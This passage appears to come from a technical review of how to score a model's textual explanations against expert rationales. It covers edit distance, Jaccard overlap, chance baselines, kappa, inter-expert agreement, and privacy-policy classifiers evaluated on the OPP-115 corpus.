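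Experts' rationales can also have several parts. Suppose a lawyer marks two separate 30-character passages and the model returns one of them exactly. If the evaluator joins the passages with a space, the normalised distance is 31 edits divided by 61 characters, or 0.51. If the evaluator compares the model's reason with the nearest passage instead, the distance is 0. Only the first method penalises the model for missing half the evidence. Neither method follows from the definition of edit distance, so a study with multi-part rationales needs to report which one it used.

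### Other ways to normalise

Dividing by the longer length is one of several ways to adjust for length. Dividing by the sum of the two lengths gives lower scores, and two texts of equal length can never score above 0.5, even if they have no character in common. Dividing by the shorter length can give scores above 1, as in the retention example, which would score 40/22, or 1.82.

Another option is to divide by the length of an alignment. Aligning two texts means writing one above the other, with a gap wherever a character has no partner. The score is the number of edited columns divided by the total number of columns, in the alignment that makes this ratio smallest. For "ab" and "ba", the best alignment has three columns: an "a" above a gap, a "b" above a "b", and a gap above an "a". Two of the three are edits, so the score is 2/3.

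| Texts | Edits | Divided by longer length | Divided by summed lengths | Divided by alignment length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "We retain indefinitely" and the lawyer's sentence | 40 | 0.65 | 0.48 | 0.65 |
| The data-sharing sentence with and without "not" | 4 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| "Partners pay users" and "Users pay partners" | 10 | 0.56 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| "ab" and "ba" | 2 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 |

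In the first two rows, the longer length equals the alignment length because one text is the other with characters removed. The two methods differ when the best alignment has gaps in both texts, as it does when words change places.

The methods also differ in whether the result obeys the triangle inequality, which requires the distance between two texts to be no greater than the sum of their distances to any third text. The raw number of edits obeys it, as 1 − J does for word overlap, but the number of edits divided by the longer text's length doesn't. Turning "ab" into "aba" takes one insertion, for a score of 1/3, and turning "aba" into "ba" takes one deletion, also for a score of 1/3. Turning "ab" directly into "ba" takes two edits, and both texts have two characters, so the score is 1, which is greater than the 2/3 total for the two steps.

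Dividing by the summed lengths also violates the triangle inequality on the same three texts, "ab", "aba" and "ba", because the two steps of 0.2 add up to less than the direct distance of 0.5. *Asymptotic Hausdorff and Language Similarity* (2026) notes that dividing by the shorter length generally fails too. Marzal and Vidal proposed dividing by the alignment length in 1993, but for decades nobody knew whether this version satisfied the inequality when all edits cost the same. Fisman, Grogin, Margalit and Weiss proved that it does in *The Normalized Edit Distance with Uniform Operation Costs is a Metric* (2022). On the three texts above, its two steps of 1/3 add up to the direct distance of 2/3.

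Fisman and colleagues also compare the alignment-length version with the generalised edit distance, which Li and Liu proposed while this question was still open. The generalised edit distance also obeys the rule. It is twice the number of edits, divided by the number of edits plus the lengths of both texts. It gives "aa" and "bb" a distance of 2/3, even though they share no letter. The alignment-length version gives 1 for texts with no character in common and less than 1 for all others.

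The triangle inequality hardly matters when an evaluator averages a model's scores against one expert, but it becomes important when they reason from one comparison to another. If a model's reason is close to one lawyer's passage, and that passage is close to a second lawyer's, the normalised distance between the model's reason and the second passage may still be surprisingly high. Raw edit counts obey the inequality, so if each of the two steps takes at most five edits, the model's reason is at most ten edits from the second lawyer's passage. The *Non-Metric Space Library Manual* adds that the normalised distance rarely violates the inequality in practice when the texts have similar lengths.

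### Software and reversed scales

Programs and papers use the name "Levenshtein" for several different calculations. Some count a substitution as two edits, a deletion and an insertion. Lecture slides by Jurafsky at Stanford give one pair of strings a distance of 5 when every edit counts as 1 and 8 when a substitution counts as 2, and they use Levenshtein's name for the second version. The documentation for the *Levenshtein* functions in RapidFuzz, a widely used software library, calls the first version "uniform Levenshtein distance" and the second "Indel distance".

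Functions called "ratio" are the most likely to cause confusion. In RapidFuzz's Levenshtein module, "distance" counts a substitution as one edit, but "ratio" divides the Indel distance by the summed lengths and subtracts the result from 1. For "We retain indefinitely" and the lawyer's sentence, "ratio" returns 1 − 40/84, or 0.52, whereas subtracting the normalised Levenshtein distance from 1 gives 0.35. RapidFuzz also has another "ratio" function that reports the Indel result on a scale from 0 to 100, so it would return 52. An evaluator who reads any of these numbers as a normalised Levenshtein distance gets both the size and the direction wrong.

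It is easy to mix up whether a higher score means more or less similarity. One example is *Threading the Needle* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a study of why people choose different labels for the same text. Chen, Liu and colleagues took the step-by-step reasoning that the language model DeepSeek R1 wrote before answering a question, and extracted the statements for and against each possible answer. To check the extraction, a trained annotator marked the relevant passages in 10 reasoning texts from each of three datasets. One measure of agreement was the "Levenshtein Ratio", defined as 1 minus the edit distance divided by the longer length. The appendix first describes all the study's measures as distances and later as similarities. The second description is correct, because the formula gives higher values to more similar texts.

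Chen and colleagues tested whether the extracted statements became more accurate when a program replaced each one with the most similar segment of the original reasoning. The table gives the Levenshtein Ratio before and after this step, with the "after" values also converted to normalised distances.

| Dataset | Ratio before | Ratio after | Distance after |
|---|---|---|---|
| VariErr NLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 0.647 | 0.794 | 0.206 |
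| Social IQa (questions about social situations) | 0.736 | 0.871 | 0.129 |
| CommonsenseQA (general knowledge) | 0.777 | 0.859 | 0.141 |

Some of this improvement was predictable. The language model sometimes paraphrased its reasoning when asked to extract from it, while the annotator marked passages in the text itself. Restoring the original wording reduces the edit distance even if the model had already identified the right point. The scores also come from only 30 texts and one annotator.

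When a text had several explanations, Chen and colleagues compared each extracted statement with all the human-marked passages for the same answer and the same side of the argument, kept the best match, and averaged the results. If the annotator marked three passages and the model returned only one of them, word for word, the model would get a perfect score for that answer and side. The ratio therefore measures how closely the extracted statements matched something the annotator marked, but not how much of the annotator's evidence they covered.

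### The score of unrelated texts

Two unrelated texts usually score below 1, because some of their characters match by chance. Bilardi and Schimd used simulations to estimate the average normalised distance between two long random strings of equal length when every character in the alphabet is equally likely. Their 99.9% confidence intervals are 0.26 to 0.29 for an alphabet of two characters, 0.49 to 0.52 for four, 0.79 to 0.82 for 16, and 0.87 to 0.90 for 32.

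The average normalised distance between two random strings cannot exceed 1 − 1/*k* for an alphabet of *k* characters. With substitutions alone, each position matches with a probability of 1/*k*. Insertions and deletions can line up further matches, which lowers the distance. For 25 letters, Rosenfeld (2024) proved in *Upper bounds on the average edit distance between two random strings* that the average for long strings is at most 0.913. Shorter strings have somewhat higher averages.

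English uses "e", "t" and the space far more than "q" or "z", so chance matches are more common than in the random strings. Unrelated English passages of equal length therefore probably score somewhat lower than these estimates. Two passages with a distance of 0.8 may agree on nothing, so the score doesn't mean they agree on a fifth of their content.

Paraphrases can score in the same range. "We keep your data forever" and "Information is retained indefinitely" have a Jaccard overlap of 0 and are 29 edits apart. Dividing by the 36 characters of the longer sentence gives a distance of 0.81. The best alignment matches only seven characters, two of them spaces, and none of the matches reflects the shared meaning. Comparing characters instead of words therefore doesn't solve the problem of paraphrase.

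### Matching variants of a word

Edit distance is more useful for recognising different forms of the same word. A program that looks for the exact word "retain" in an explanation misses "retained", which is two edits away. It can match such forms by accepting any word within a fixed number of edits.

Patil (2025), in *Framework for Machine Evaluation of Reasoning Completeness in Large Language Models*, used this method to test whether a language model's explanations mention the words that best predict the label. The influential words came from a logistic regression, a separate, simpler classifier that assigns a visible weight to each word or pair of neighbouring words. For each text, Patil took the five most influential and divided them into those that supported the predicted label and those that counted against it. The score is the share of each group that the explanation mentions.

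On a set of short descriptions of things such as albums and companies, explanations of correct predictions contained 52.0% of the supporting words under exact matching and 61.3% under tolerant matching. The share rose from 53.3% to 58.1% on news articles, but only from 36.8% to 37.6% on film reviews.

Patil interprets the additional matches as evidence that the explanations paraphrase the influential words. But edit distance measures similarity in spelling, so the matches show only that the explanations contain words spelled like the influential ones. "Retain" is one edit from "remain" and two from "retained", so a threshold loose enough to match it with "retained" also matches it with "remain". "Keep" means almost the same as "retain" but is five edits away. Patil tuned the threshold by experiment but doesn't give its value, so a reader can't judge how many of the new matches are accidental.

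The results for words that count against the label suggest that some of the matches added by tolerant matching may be false. On a collection of online comments labelled with emotions, tolerant matching raised the share of supporting words that matched the rationales from 41.8% to 44.4% in explanations of correct predictions. The share for opposing words rose more, from 37.4% to 44.1%, which almost eliminated the difference between the two groups. Patil also tried reducing words to their dictionary form before matching, which links "retain" to "retained" but not to "remain".

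## What counts as a high score: random text, chance agreement and a second expert

An evaluator needs two other scores to interpret a Jaccard overlap of 0.45 between a model's reason and a lawyer's passage. The first is the chance level, which is the score expected from an uninformed explanation of the same length. An overlap of 0.45 is poor if random words from the same paragraph would score 0.5. The second is expert-expert agreement, which is the score one expert's rationale gets against another's for the same text and label. If a second lawyer's passage would score only 0.4, then 0.45 is a very good result.

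### Random selections and whole paragraphs

Suppose a paragraph has *N* words, an expert marked a share *q* of them, and a model picks a share *p* at random. Each of the model's *pN* words has a probability *q* of being one of the expert's, so the two selections have about *pqN* words in common. Together they cover *pN* + *qN* − *pqN* words, since the shared ones would otherwise count twice. Dividing the first number by the second gives

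chance overlap ≈ *pq* / (*p* + *q* − *pq*)

If both sides select half the paragraph, the overlap expected by chance is 0.25/0.75, or 0.33. If both select two thirds, it is 0.5, which is the cut-off CUAD uses for a match.

An even simpler uninformed answer is to quote the whole paragraph. This includes everything the expert marked, and the two texts combined make up the whole paragraph, so the overlap equals *q*. The table compares this with a random selection of the same length as the expert's.

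| Share the expert marked | Random selection | Whole paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 25% | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| 50% | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 67% | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 90% | 0.82 | 0.90 |

The chance overlap always rises with *p*, so a model that picks words at random scores highest by quoting everything. Edit distance has the same weakness. If a lawyer marked 60% of a paragraph's characters, the whole paragraph has a normalised Levenshtein distance of 0.40 from the lawyer's text. By contrast, precision, the share of the model's words that the expert also marked, averages *q* for a random selection, however many words the model picks.

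The formula for chance overlap works well for scattered words in a long text, but real rationales are often unbroken passages, for which its estimate can be far too low. If two 50-word passages are placed at random in a 100-word paragraph, their average overlap by position is 0.54, because both usually cover the middle of the paragraph. The formula gives 0.33. Comparing distinct words instead of positions raises the chance level further, since words such as "we" and "the" recur throughout a text.

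Measuring the chance level is therefore safer than calculating it. An evaluator can draw many random passages from the same paragraph, each as long as the model's reason, score them against the expert's text and average the scores. This also works for edit distance, whose chance level has no comparably simple formula.

### Court cases and random paragraphs

Random selection was a surprisingly strong baseline in an early study of legal classifiers. In *Deconfounding Legal Judgment Prediction for European Court of Human Rights Cases*, T.Y.S.S, Xu and colleagues (2022) trained BERT-based classifiers on the facts of cases before the court. Some predicted whether the court had found any violation of the human rights convention, and others predicted which of the convention's articles were involved.

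The researchers used Integrated Gradients to give each paragraph an importance score. If an expert had marked 12 paragraphs of a case as relevant, for example, the researchers took the classifier's 12 highest-scoring paragraphs and calculated the percentage that the expert had also marked. The table gives the average percentages for random paragraphs, an ordinary classifier and the classifier that agreed best with the experts.

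| What the classifier predicted | Random | Ordinary | Best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any violation (validation cases) | 38.7 | 39.0 | 44.4 |
| Any violation (test cases) | 28.2 | 29.7 | 34.5 |
| Articles the applicant relied on | 36.7 | 39.1 | 44.8 |
| Articles the court found violated | 36.7 | 40.1 | 46.0 |
| Articles found violated, given those relied on | 36.7 | 41.4 | 44.9 |

The ordinary classifiers scored between 0.4 and 4.7 points above random selection, and the standard errors of the individual scores were about 3 to 4.5 points. Raw scores can also be misleading. In the first two rows, the ordinary classifier scored more than nine points lower on the test cases than on the validation cases. Random selection also fell by ten points, so the drop mainly reflects how much of each case the expert had marked.

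In this study, the ordinary classifier had low agreement and also relied on paragraph numbers to predict violations. Many "no violation" cases in the training data were complaints that the court had rejected on formal grounds, and their paragraphs had lower numbers than those of other cases. The classifier's F1 at predicting violations fell from 81 to 51 when T.Y.S.S and colleagues deleted the paragraph numbers from the test cases. For their best classifier, they also deleted the numbers from the training data and trained the network to ignore the country concerned, the length of the text and a list of words that an expert considered legally irrelevant, such as "represented". These changes raised agreement to between 6 and 9 points above random selection.

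These results are from 2022 and can't be used to predict how current models would score. But they show that 40% agreement with an expert can mean almost nothing when random paragraphs reach 37%.

### Cohen's kappa

Cohen's kappa builds the chance level into the score. It starts from the share of words on which two annotators made the same decision, whether that was to mark the word or to leave it unmarked. If *pₒ* is this share and *pₑ* is the share expected by chance, then

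κ = (*pₒ* − *pₑ*) / (1 − *pₑ*)

A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance, and a negative value means less.

Suppose an expert and a model each mark 60 words of a 100-word paragraph and have 36 in common. Together they mark 84 words, so the Jaccard overlap is 36/84, or 0.43. F1 is 36/60, or 0.60, but kappa is 0 because they agree no more often than they would by chance. They agree on 52% of the words, the 36 both marked and the 16 neither marked. By chance they would both mark a word with probability 0.6 × 0.6 and both leave it unmarked with probability 0.4 × 0.4, which also adds up to 52%.

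Now suppose each side marks only 10 of the 100 words and they share six. Jaccard overlap is 6/14 and F1 is 6/10, the same as before. But two random selections of this size would share only one word on average, and kappa is 0.56.

Kappa is closely related to F1. If the two sides mark *a* and *b* words and share *k*, the number they would share by chance is *c* = *ab*/*N*. The formulas then become

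F1 = *k* / ((*a* + *b*)/2)  and  κ = (*k* − *c*) / ((*a* + *b*)/2 − *c*)

Kappa is F1 with the overlap expected by chance subtracted from both the numerator and denominator. Brandl and Eberle chose it over F1 partly because F1 doesn't correct for chance agreement.

Correcting for chance makes kappa depend on the length of the surrounding text. If the two 60-word selections came from a 1,000-word policy instead of a 100-word paragraph, the chance overlap would fall from 36 words to 3.6, and kappa would rise from 0 to 0.57. This is reasonable, because finding the right part of a long document is harder, but kappas from single paragraphs aren't comparable with kappas from complete documents. Kappa also requires a decision on every word of the input, so it can't score free-text explanations.

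### How closely experts agree with each other

T.Y.S.S and colleagues suggested that agreement between experts would be an intuitive upper limit for a classifier's score, but they knew of no study that had measured it for these cases. Some of the same researchers measured it a year later in *From Dissonance to Insights* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and colleagues, 2023). Two specialists in human rights law read the facts of 40 cases. For each article that the applicant relied on, they predicted the outcome and highlighted the text that supported their prediction, which produced 76 pairs of a case and an article.

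The average kappa was 0.24, ranging from −0.03 to 0.56. Values between 0.2 and 0.4 are commonly called "fair" agreement, and those between 0.4 and 0.6 "moderate". Only 13 of the 76 pairs reached the moderate range. The cases averaged 2,764 words, of which one specialist marked 485 and the other 373. Putting these averages into the chance formula gives an overlap of 0.08, while a kappa of 0.24 corresponds to a Jaccard overlap of roughly 0.2. The specialists therefore agreed well above chance, but a classifier would need to score only about 0.2 against one specialist to match that specialist as closely as the other did.

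Xu and colleagues attribute the specialists' disagreement mainly to missing legal context. For instance, the specialists did not know which allegation was the main one, and they knew that a case concerned Article 6, on fair trials, but not which part of it. Carelessness is an unlikely explanation, since both specialists had helped refine the instructions on ten practice cases.

Agreement was much higher in a collection of 989 news articles that two annotators searched for 11 signs of forced labour. Both annotators read 100 of the articles, and their rationales had an IOU of 0.73, according to Brandl and Eberle. Random selections would reach 0.73 only if each covered about 84% of an article. Some of the signs, such as excessive overtime, are fairly concrete, which may have made the evidence easier to identify.

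Brandl and Eberle recruited three annotators for a harder task. The annotators read 104 claims about climate change, each with five statements from Wikipedia, and marked the words that supported or contradicted the claim. The average kappa between pairs of annotators was 0.36. One claim, that the polar bear population has been growing, had no place or period attached. Some of the five statements with it gave specific dates, and one mentioned bears but not polar bears, so annotators could reasonably disagree about whether these statements were relevant.

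Agreement on forced labour was not necessarily twice as high, even though 0.73 is about twice 0.36. When annotators only choose whether or not to mark each word, a kappa of 0.36 corresponds to a Jaccard overlap of 0.27 if both mark 10% of the text, but 0.59 if both mark 60%. Two studies are comparable only if they use the same measure or report how much each annotator marked.

Experts can also agree about the central evidence and still get a low Jaccard overlap. In *ILDC for CJPE* (Malik, Sanjay and colleagues, 2021), five legal experts (a law professor and students) read 56 Indian Supreme Court cases with the decisions removed. Working separately, they predicted each decision and marked the sentences that explained it. Any two of them made the same prediction in 86% to 95% of cases. However, three marked a broad range of reasons, including the applicable law and questions of jurisdiction,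 while the other two often marked only the minimum that led to the decision.

The highest score between any two experts was 0.91, between one of the minimal annotators and one of the broad ones. This score was on the overlap coefficient, which divides the number of shared words by the size of the smaller set. Nearly everything in the shorter explanation was also in the longer one, but Jaccard overlap would penalise such a pair for the difference in length.

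Malik and colleagues also compared each of five experts' rationales with a classifier's explanations and found a Jaccard overlap of 0.32 or 0.33 every time. The explanations consisted of the most influential sentences, about 40% of the total, from the parts of a case that supported the prediction. If an expert and the classifier each marked 40% of a case at random, their overlap would be about 0.25. Random selection may also be too weak a baseline, because the reasons for an Indian judgment usually appear near the end. A program that always quoted the last few paragraphs might score well without analyzing the case.

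Readers' explanations vary even when the label is easy. In *Explanation Variability in Text Classification*, Bogaert, Escouflaire and colleagues (2026) selected ten of 60 short excerpts from French-language newspapers and a news website in Belgium. All ten had been unanimously classified as news or as opinion by 26 journalism students. Including later recruits, 41 or 42 readers highlighted each excerpt in three colours to show how important each word was. The researchers measured agreement by correlating each reader's highlights with the average of everyone else's. Readers agreed slightly more on opinion pieces, which contain obvious signs of the author's attitude, than on news.

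Bogaert and colleagues also trained 100 copies of one classifier that differed only in the order of their training texts. When they considered only the most important word in each explanation, agreement fell among readers and fell much more among classifiers. A classifier's match with an expert may therefore partly depend on which copy the evaluator tested.

Agreement between two experts is a useful comparison, but it isn't an upper limit, because a model can agree with each expert better than the experts agree with each other. Suppose two experts each mark six words and share three, for a Jaccard overlap of 3/9, or 0.33. A model that selects all nine words marked by either expert scores 6/9, or 0.67, against each of them, and one that selects only the three shared words scores 3/6, or 0.5. Both scores are higher than 0.33, although neither model selects any evidence that the experts missed.

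### Combining several experts

An evaluator with rationales from several experts can combine them into a single reference or compare the model's explanation with each rationale separately. The combined reference can be the union, which includes every word that any expert marked, or the majority, which includes the words that more than half of the experts marked. If the comparisons are separate, the evaluator can keep the best score or the mean.

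These choices can change which model looks best. Suppose expert A marks words 1–12 of a text, expert B marks 5–12 and expert C marks 9–24. The union is 1–24, and the majority selection is 5–12. The table gives the Jaccard overlap by position for three models.

| Words the model selects | Union | Majority | Best match | Mean of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–12 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.62 |
| 13–24 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
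| 1–24 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.50 |

Scoring against the union of the experts' rationales favours long explanations and raises the scores of uninformed ones. If three experts each marked a random 30% of a paragraph, their union would cover about 66% of it. Quoting the whole paragraph would then score 0.66, compared with 0.30 against a single expert. Real experts overlap more than that, so the effect is smaller. The union is most suitable when each expert has marked some of the valid evidence and an evaluator wants to know whether the model chose anything that no expert considered relevant. Precision measures this better than Jaccard overlap.

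A majority reference removes individual quirks, but it also removes valid evidence that only one expert noticed. If the experts chose different but equally good sentences, the reference may be empty. Brandl and Eberle averaged the annotators' marks and applied a threshold of 0.5. With an even number of annotators, the result depends on whether a word marked by exactly half of them passes. If there are only two annotators and such words pass, the reference includes every word that either one marked. Otherwise, it includes only the words that both marked.

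Taking the best match is fairest when each expert's rationale is a complete justification by itself, because a model then needs to agree with only one of them. Chen and colleagues used a version of this method for their extracted statements. But every additional expert gives an uninformed explanation another chance to match, so the random baseline should also take the best of the same number of comparisons. Agreement between experts should be calculated the same way. If the model's score is the best of three matches, each expert should be compared with three others, or the model should be compared with only two experts at a time.

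Some projects have experts settle on one answer instead. One example is *PROSLEX*, a set of Indian court documents labelled with criminal statutes. *PROSLEX* (2026) used ROUGE-L to measure the agreement between two legal experts' explanations before adjudication produced a single reference. ROUGE-L is based on the longest sequence of words that occurs in the same order in both texts, with or without gaps. Adjudication can correct mistakes, but the final text does not show where the experts differed, so a project should also publish the original explanations.

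Using only one expert is risky even if that expert is competent. In *Pre-trained Language Models for the Legal Domain*, Paul, Mandal and colleagues (2023) compared five classifiers with each of the five Indian experts separately. They measured how far the distribution of a classifier's attention over a case differed from the distribution of the expert's marks. CustomInLawBERT was the closest of the five classifiers to expert 5 but only the fourth closest to expert 2, so a study using just one of these experts could have ranked it first or fourth.

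### When the expert's text is not the right answer

All these comparisons treat the expert's text as correct and complete, but many annotators mark only enough evidence to justify the label. Suppose three sentences in a privacy policy each clearly state that the company keeps data indefinitely. A lawyer marks one of them, and the model quotes another. The overlap by position is 0, even though the model's sentence supports the label equally well. If the lawyer and the model each choose one of the three at random, they will agree only a third of the time, and so would two lawyers. Comparing the first lawyer with a second would show that the low score comes from the instructions to mark only enough evidence, not from the model.

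Herrewijnen and colleagues recommend choosing the measure based on whether the expert's or the model's selection is incomplete. If the expert marked only some of the evidence but the model selected all of it, recall is more suitable because it doesn't penalise the model for valid evidence the expert left out. If the expert marked everything but the model returned only its top three sentences, precision is more suitable. If both selections are incomplete, both measures will be low and hard to interpret. Jaccard overlap suits cases where both the expert and the model tried to mark everything.

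But a model can get perfect recall by quoting the whole paragraph. The experts could instead mark all the evidence from the start, or judge whether the model's additional passages also support the label, though either option would take more of their time.

Experts also make mistakes, and a comparison with one expert counts each mistake against the model. Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Legalese*, tested how often this might happen in privacy policies. They used the language model GPT-5.1 to extract statements from 10,000 policies and assign attributes to each, such as the type of data or the purpose of sharing it. They tested these attributes, not rationales, so their results are only indirect evidence about marked passages.

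For a random sample of statements, one person chose the attributes without seeing the model's answers. Where that person's answer differed from the model's, a second person saw both without knowing their source and picked the more accurate one. The second person chose the model's answer in 349 of the 583 disagreements (60%), and more often than the first person's for 14 of the 17 attributes. The preference was statistically significant for four attributes, all in the model's favour.

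The model agreed with the first person about the purpose of data sharing on only 52 of 100 statements, but the second person preferred the model's answer on 30 of the other 48. If the 52 shared answers and the second person's choices were all correct, the model was right on 82 statements and the first person on 70. Many of the disagreements across the study involved distinctions open to interpretation. Tang and colleagues give the example of data shared to measure the success of an advertising campaign, which could count as advertising, analytics or both.

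The two evaluators co-wrote the study, which also produced the categories and the model's instructions. They may therefore have interpreted ambiguous statements in line with those instructions, and other privacy experts might have sided with the model less often.

The same design would work for rationales. A second lawyer could read the label and two passages, one from the model and one from the first lawyer, and choose the better justification without knowing who selected which. The passages would need to be similar in length and format, because a three-word quotation next to a complete sentence could reveal which came from the model.

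## Privacy-policy classifiers scored against legal annotators

The model that answered "We retain indefinitely" was trained on the OPP-115 corpus (Online Privacy Policies, set of 115), and its evaluators took their expert rationales from the same corpus. Wilson, Schaub and colleagues (2016, *The Creation and Analysis of a Website Privacy Policy Corpus*) built it from 115 privacy policies, about 267,000 words in total, from websites of US companies in 15 sectors, such as news and shopping.

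### What the law students marked

Privacy experts, public policy experts and legal scholars designed the labels, and ten law students applied them. Later studies usually call the students "legal experts", although none of the students helped design the labels.

Three students read each policy independently, taking 72 minutes on average. An annotation program showed them one paragraph-length segment at a time. For each data practice they found, they chose one of ten categories and filled in details specific to that category. For "data retention", for example, the details include the type of information and the purpose of keeping it. The students had to highlight supporting text for every mandatory detail unless they entered "unspecified". Altogether they highlighted about 103,000 passages.

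Each highlighted passage therefore supports only one detail of the category, which makes it an awkward rationale for the category as a whole. In the retention example, a student might highlight "We retain indefinitely" for the length of storage and "all the information we gather about you" for the type of information. The sentence also gives the company's purpose, to make repeat visits "more efficient, practical, and relevant". The model's reason, "We retain indefinitely", scores very differently depending on which passage is used as the expert rationale.

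| Expert rationale | Jaccard overlap with the model's reason |
|---|---|
| Length of storage | 1.00 |
| Type of information | 0.11 |
| Purpose | 0 |
| The full sentence | 0.12 |

Silva and colleagues don't explain how they turned several highlights into one rationale for each label.

Wilson and colleagues also released versions of the corpus that merge different students' annotations. When two or three students seem to have marked the same practice, the merged passage runs from the first word that any of them highlighted to the last. If one student highlighted words 1–10 of a segment and another highlighted words 8–30, the merged passage is words 1–30. A model that matched the first student exactly would have an overlap by position of only 0.33 with the merged passage. Merged passages are at least as long as the union of the students' highlights, so scoring against them also favours long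 reasons. A segment gets a category label if at least two of the three students found that category in it.

### How far the students agreed

Wilson and colleagues measured agreement on categories with Fleiss' kappa, which extends the idea of Cohen's kappa to more than two annotators. Agreement was highest for "do not track" (0.91), a practice that policies tend to mention by name, and lowest for "other" (0.49). Kappa was 0.76 for both first-party collection and third-party sharing, the two most common categories, but only 0.55 for data retention.

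These values measure only how often the students found the same category in a segment, not whether they highlighted the same words. Wilson and colleagues mention a "relative lack of agreement" about which text to select but give no overlap score for the highlights. There is therefore no expert-expert score to compare with a model's overlap with the students' passages.

The students disagreed even about short, plain sentences. In *Taking disagreements into consideration*, Wang, Ma and colleagues split the corpus into 13,209 sentences and found that all three students had assigned "data retention" to only 39 of them. Some students labeled "You can delete cookies using your browser settings" as first-party collection, but others did not.

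Wang and colleagues trained four types of classifier on labels from one student, labels two students agreed on, and labels all three agreed on. Scores rose with the level of agreement in nearly every category. In the "other" category, F1 rose from 0.82 to 0.91. Changing the reference labels changed the results by 0.03 to 0.06, while changing the classifier changed them by at most 0.02. Scores probably rose partly because sentences that all three students label alike are easier to classify.

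### A classifier that quotes its reasons

Silva and colleagues built their 2024 system from three language models. The first is LLaMA2, an openly available model that they trained further on OPP-115. It reads a paragraph and produces labels, each with a reason. A simple program then discards any reason that doesn't occur word for word in the paragraph.

A second LLaMA2 receives the label and the paragraph with the reason blanked out, and fills in the blank. In the retention example, the input would have a blank before "all the information we gather about you", and the model might write "We permanently store". The idea is that a correct label and the surrounding text should make the meaning of the missing words fairly predictable.

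The third model, a version of BERT, compares the label, the original reason and the replacement, and accepts or rejects the pair. To train it, the researchers ran the first two models on the training paragraphs and marked each pair acceptable if its label was correct. The verifier therefore learned to detect wrong labels, but its training did not penalise a poor excerpt with a correct label.

The first model alone found 85% of the correct labels, but only 38% of the labels it produced were right. With all three models, the filtering lowered recall to 60% and raised precision to 69%. These figures are macro averages, which here count each label equally, however rare it is.

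The researchers trained the system on 2,948 paragraphs from 90 policies and tested it on 683 paragraphs from the other 25. They split the vague category "other" into three, which gave 12 labels. A paragraph can have several labels, so the test paragraphs had 1,115 in total.

For comparison, the researchers trained PrivBERT, the model adapted to privacy policies. It classified better, with a macro F1 of 0.76 against 0.63. The table gives the F1 and the students' agreement for the nine categories that the researchers left unchanged.

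| Category | Students' kappa | PrivBERT | Three-model system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not track | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| International and specific audiences | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.66 |
| First-party collection | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| Third-party sharing | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| User access, editing and deletion | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| Policy change | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Data security | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
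| User choice | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| Data retention | 0.55 | 0.77 | 0.54 |

The three-model system was better only on data security. The results for rare labels are unreliable because the test set contained 26 cases of data retention and five of "do not track". The system beat the other models that generate their labels as text. T5 scored 0.58, LLaMA2 trained to give labels alone scored 0.57, and GPT-4, which received only instructions, scored 0.55.

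### Overlap with the students' passages

The table shows how often the system's reasons, the random excerpts and PrivBERT's LIME words in the study by Silva and colleagues reached a given Jaccard overlap with the students' passages.

| Overlap | Three-model system | Random excerpts | LIME words for PrivBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 50% | 57.9% | 16.2% | 18.3% |
| 10% to 50% | 33.3% | 37.9% | 62.9% |
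| Below 10% | 8.8% | 45.9% | 18.8% |

The system's lead over random excerpts is good evidence that it finds text the students considered relevant. Each random excerpt covered the same share of its paragraph as a student's passage typically did, so length alone is unlikely to explain the lead. A more demanding baseline would quote the sentence that contains a typical word for the label, such as "retain" for data retention. It would show how much the system adds to a keyword search.

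Silva and colleagues conclude from the LIME column that PrivBERT's explanations are much worse. They also argue that these explanations are less useful in practice, because most of LIME's words were closely tied to the name of the category, such as "third" for third-party sharing. A reader who wants to know what a company does with their data learns nothing from "third" but can learn it from a quotation such as "We retain indefinitely". For that reader, a less accurate classifier that quotes the policy may be more useful than a more accurate one that lists words.

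But the scores don't show that the three-model system explains its own decisions better than LIME explains PrivBERT's. The researchers trained PrivBERT only on labels, while they trained LLaMA2 on the students' passages, from which it could learn how long the passages usually are and where they begin and end. Much of the difference in scores may come from that training. One way to test this is to train a second model to select passages for PrivBERT's labels, which the researchers later did.

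The format of LIME's output also limited its scores. Its lists never exceeded about 150 characters, or roughly 25 words. Jaccard overlap cannot exceed the size of the smaller word set divided by the size of the larger, so LIME's lists scored below 50% against any passage of more than about 50 distinct words.

The random excerpts are a poor baseline for LIME because the words LIME picks are scattered. Suppose a paragraph has 100 different words and a student highlighted the first 30. An unbroken 30-word excerpt from a random place reaches an overlap of 50% in 15% of cases and falls below 10% in 65%. Thirty words picked separately from across the paragraph almost never reach 50%, but they fall below 10% in only about 4% of cases. By that comparison, LIME's 18.3% in the top band could be far above chance, while its small share of very low overlaps could result from scattering. Comparing LIME's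 word lists with random ones of the same length would have settled the question.

The researchers explained only the label PrivBERT was most confident in, which probably gave it another advantage over the other system, since such labels are more often correct. They state that LIME can't handle several labels at once, but LIME needs only a probability for the label it is explaining, so an evaluator could run it separately for each label PrivBERT assigns.

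The researchers don't say how they scored reasons for wrong labels. About 28% of the three-model system's labels were wrong, and the students had highlighted nothing to support them. If each of these reasons had scored 0, at least 28% of the results would be in the lowest band, but only 8.8% are. The researchers must therefore have left out most of these reasons or compared them with passages that supported a different label.

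The system found 64% of the students' labels. If the 57.9% covers only reasons for correct labels, the system gave both the right label and a passage with at least 50% overlap for about 37% of the students' labels.

The study reports normalised Levenshtein distance only in scatter plots. Each dot is one pair of texts, with its position showing their lengths and its colour showing the distance. The system's dots lie closer to the diagonal than the random ones, which means its reasons were closer in length to the students' passages. The plots don't give an average distance or the share of pairs below any cut-off, so only the study's word-overlap results can support a numerical comparison.

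### PrivPRISM

Two years later, the group combined PrivBERT's better classification with readable excerpts in *PrivPRISM* (Silva, Denipitiyage and colleagues, 2026). They compared the privacy declarations of 7,770 mobile games on Google Play with the games' privacy policies and found discrepancies in nearly 53% of the games.

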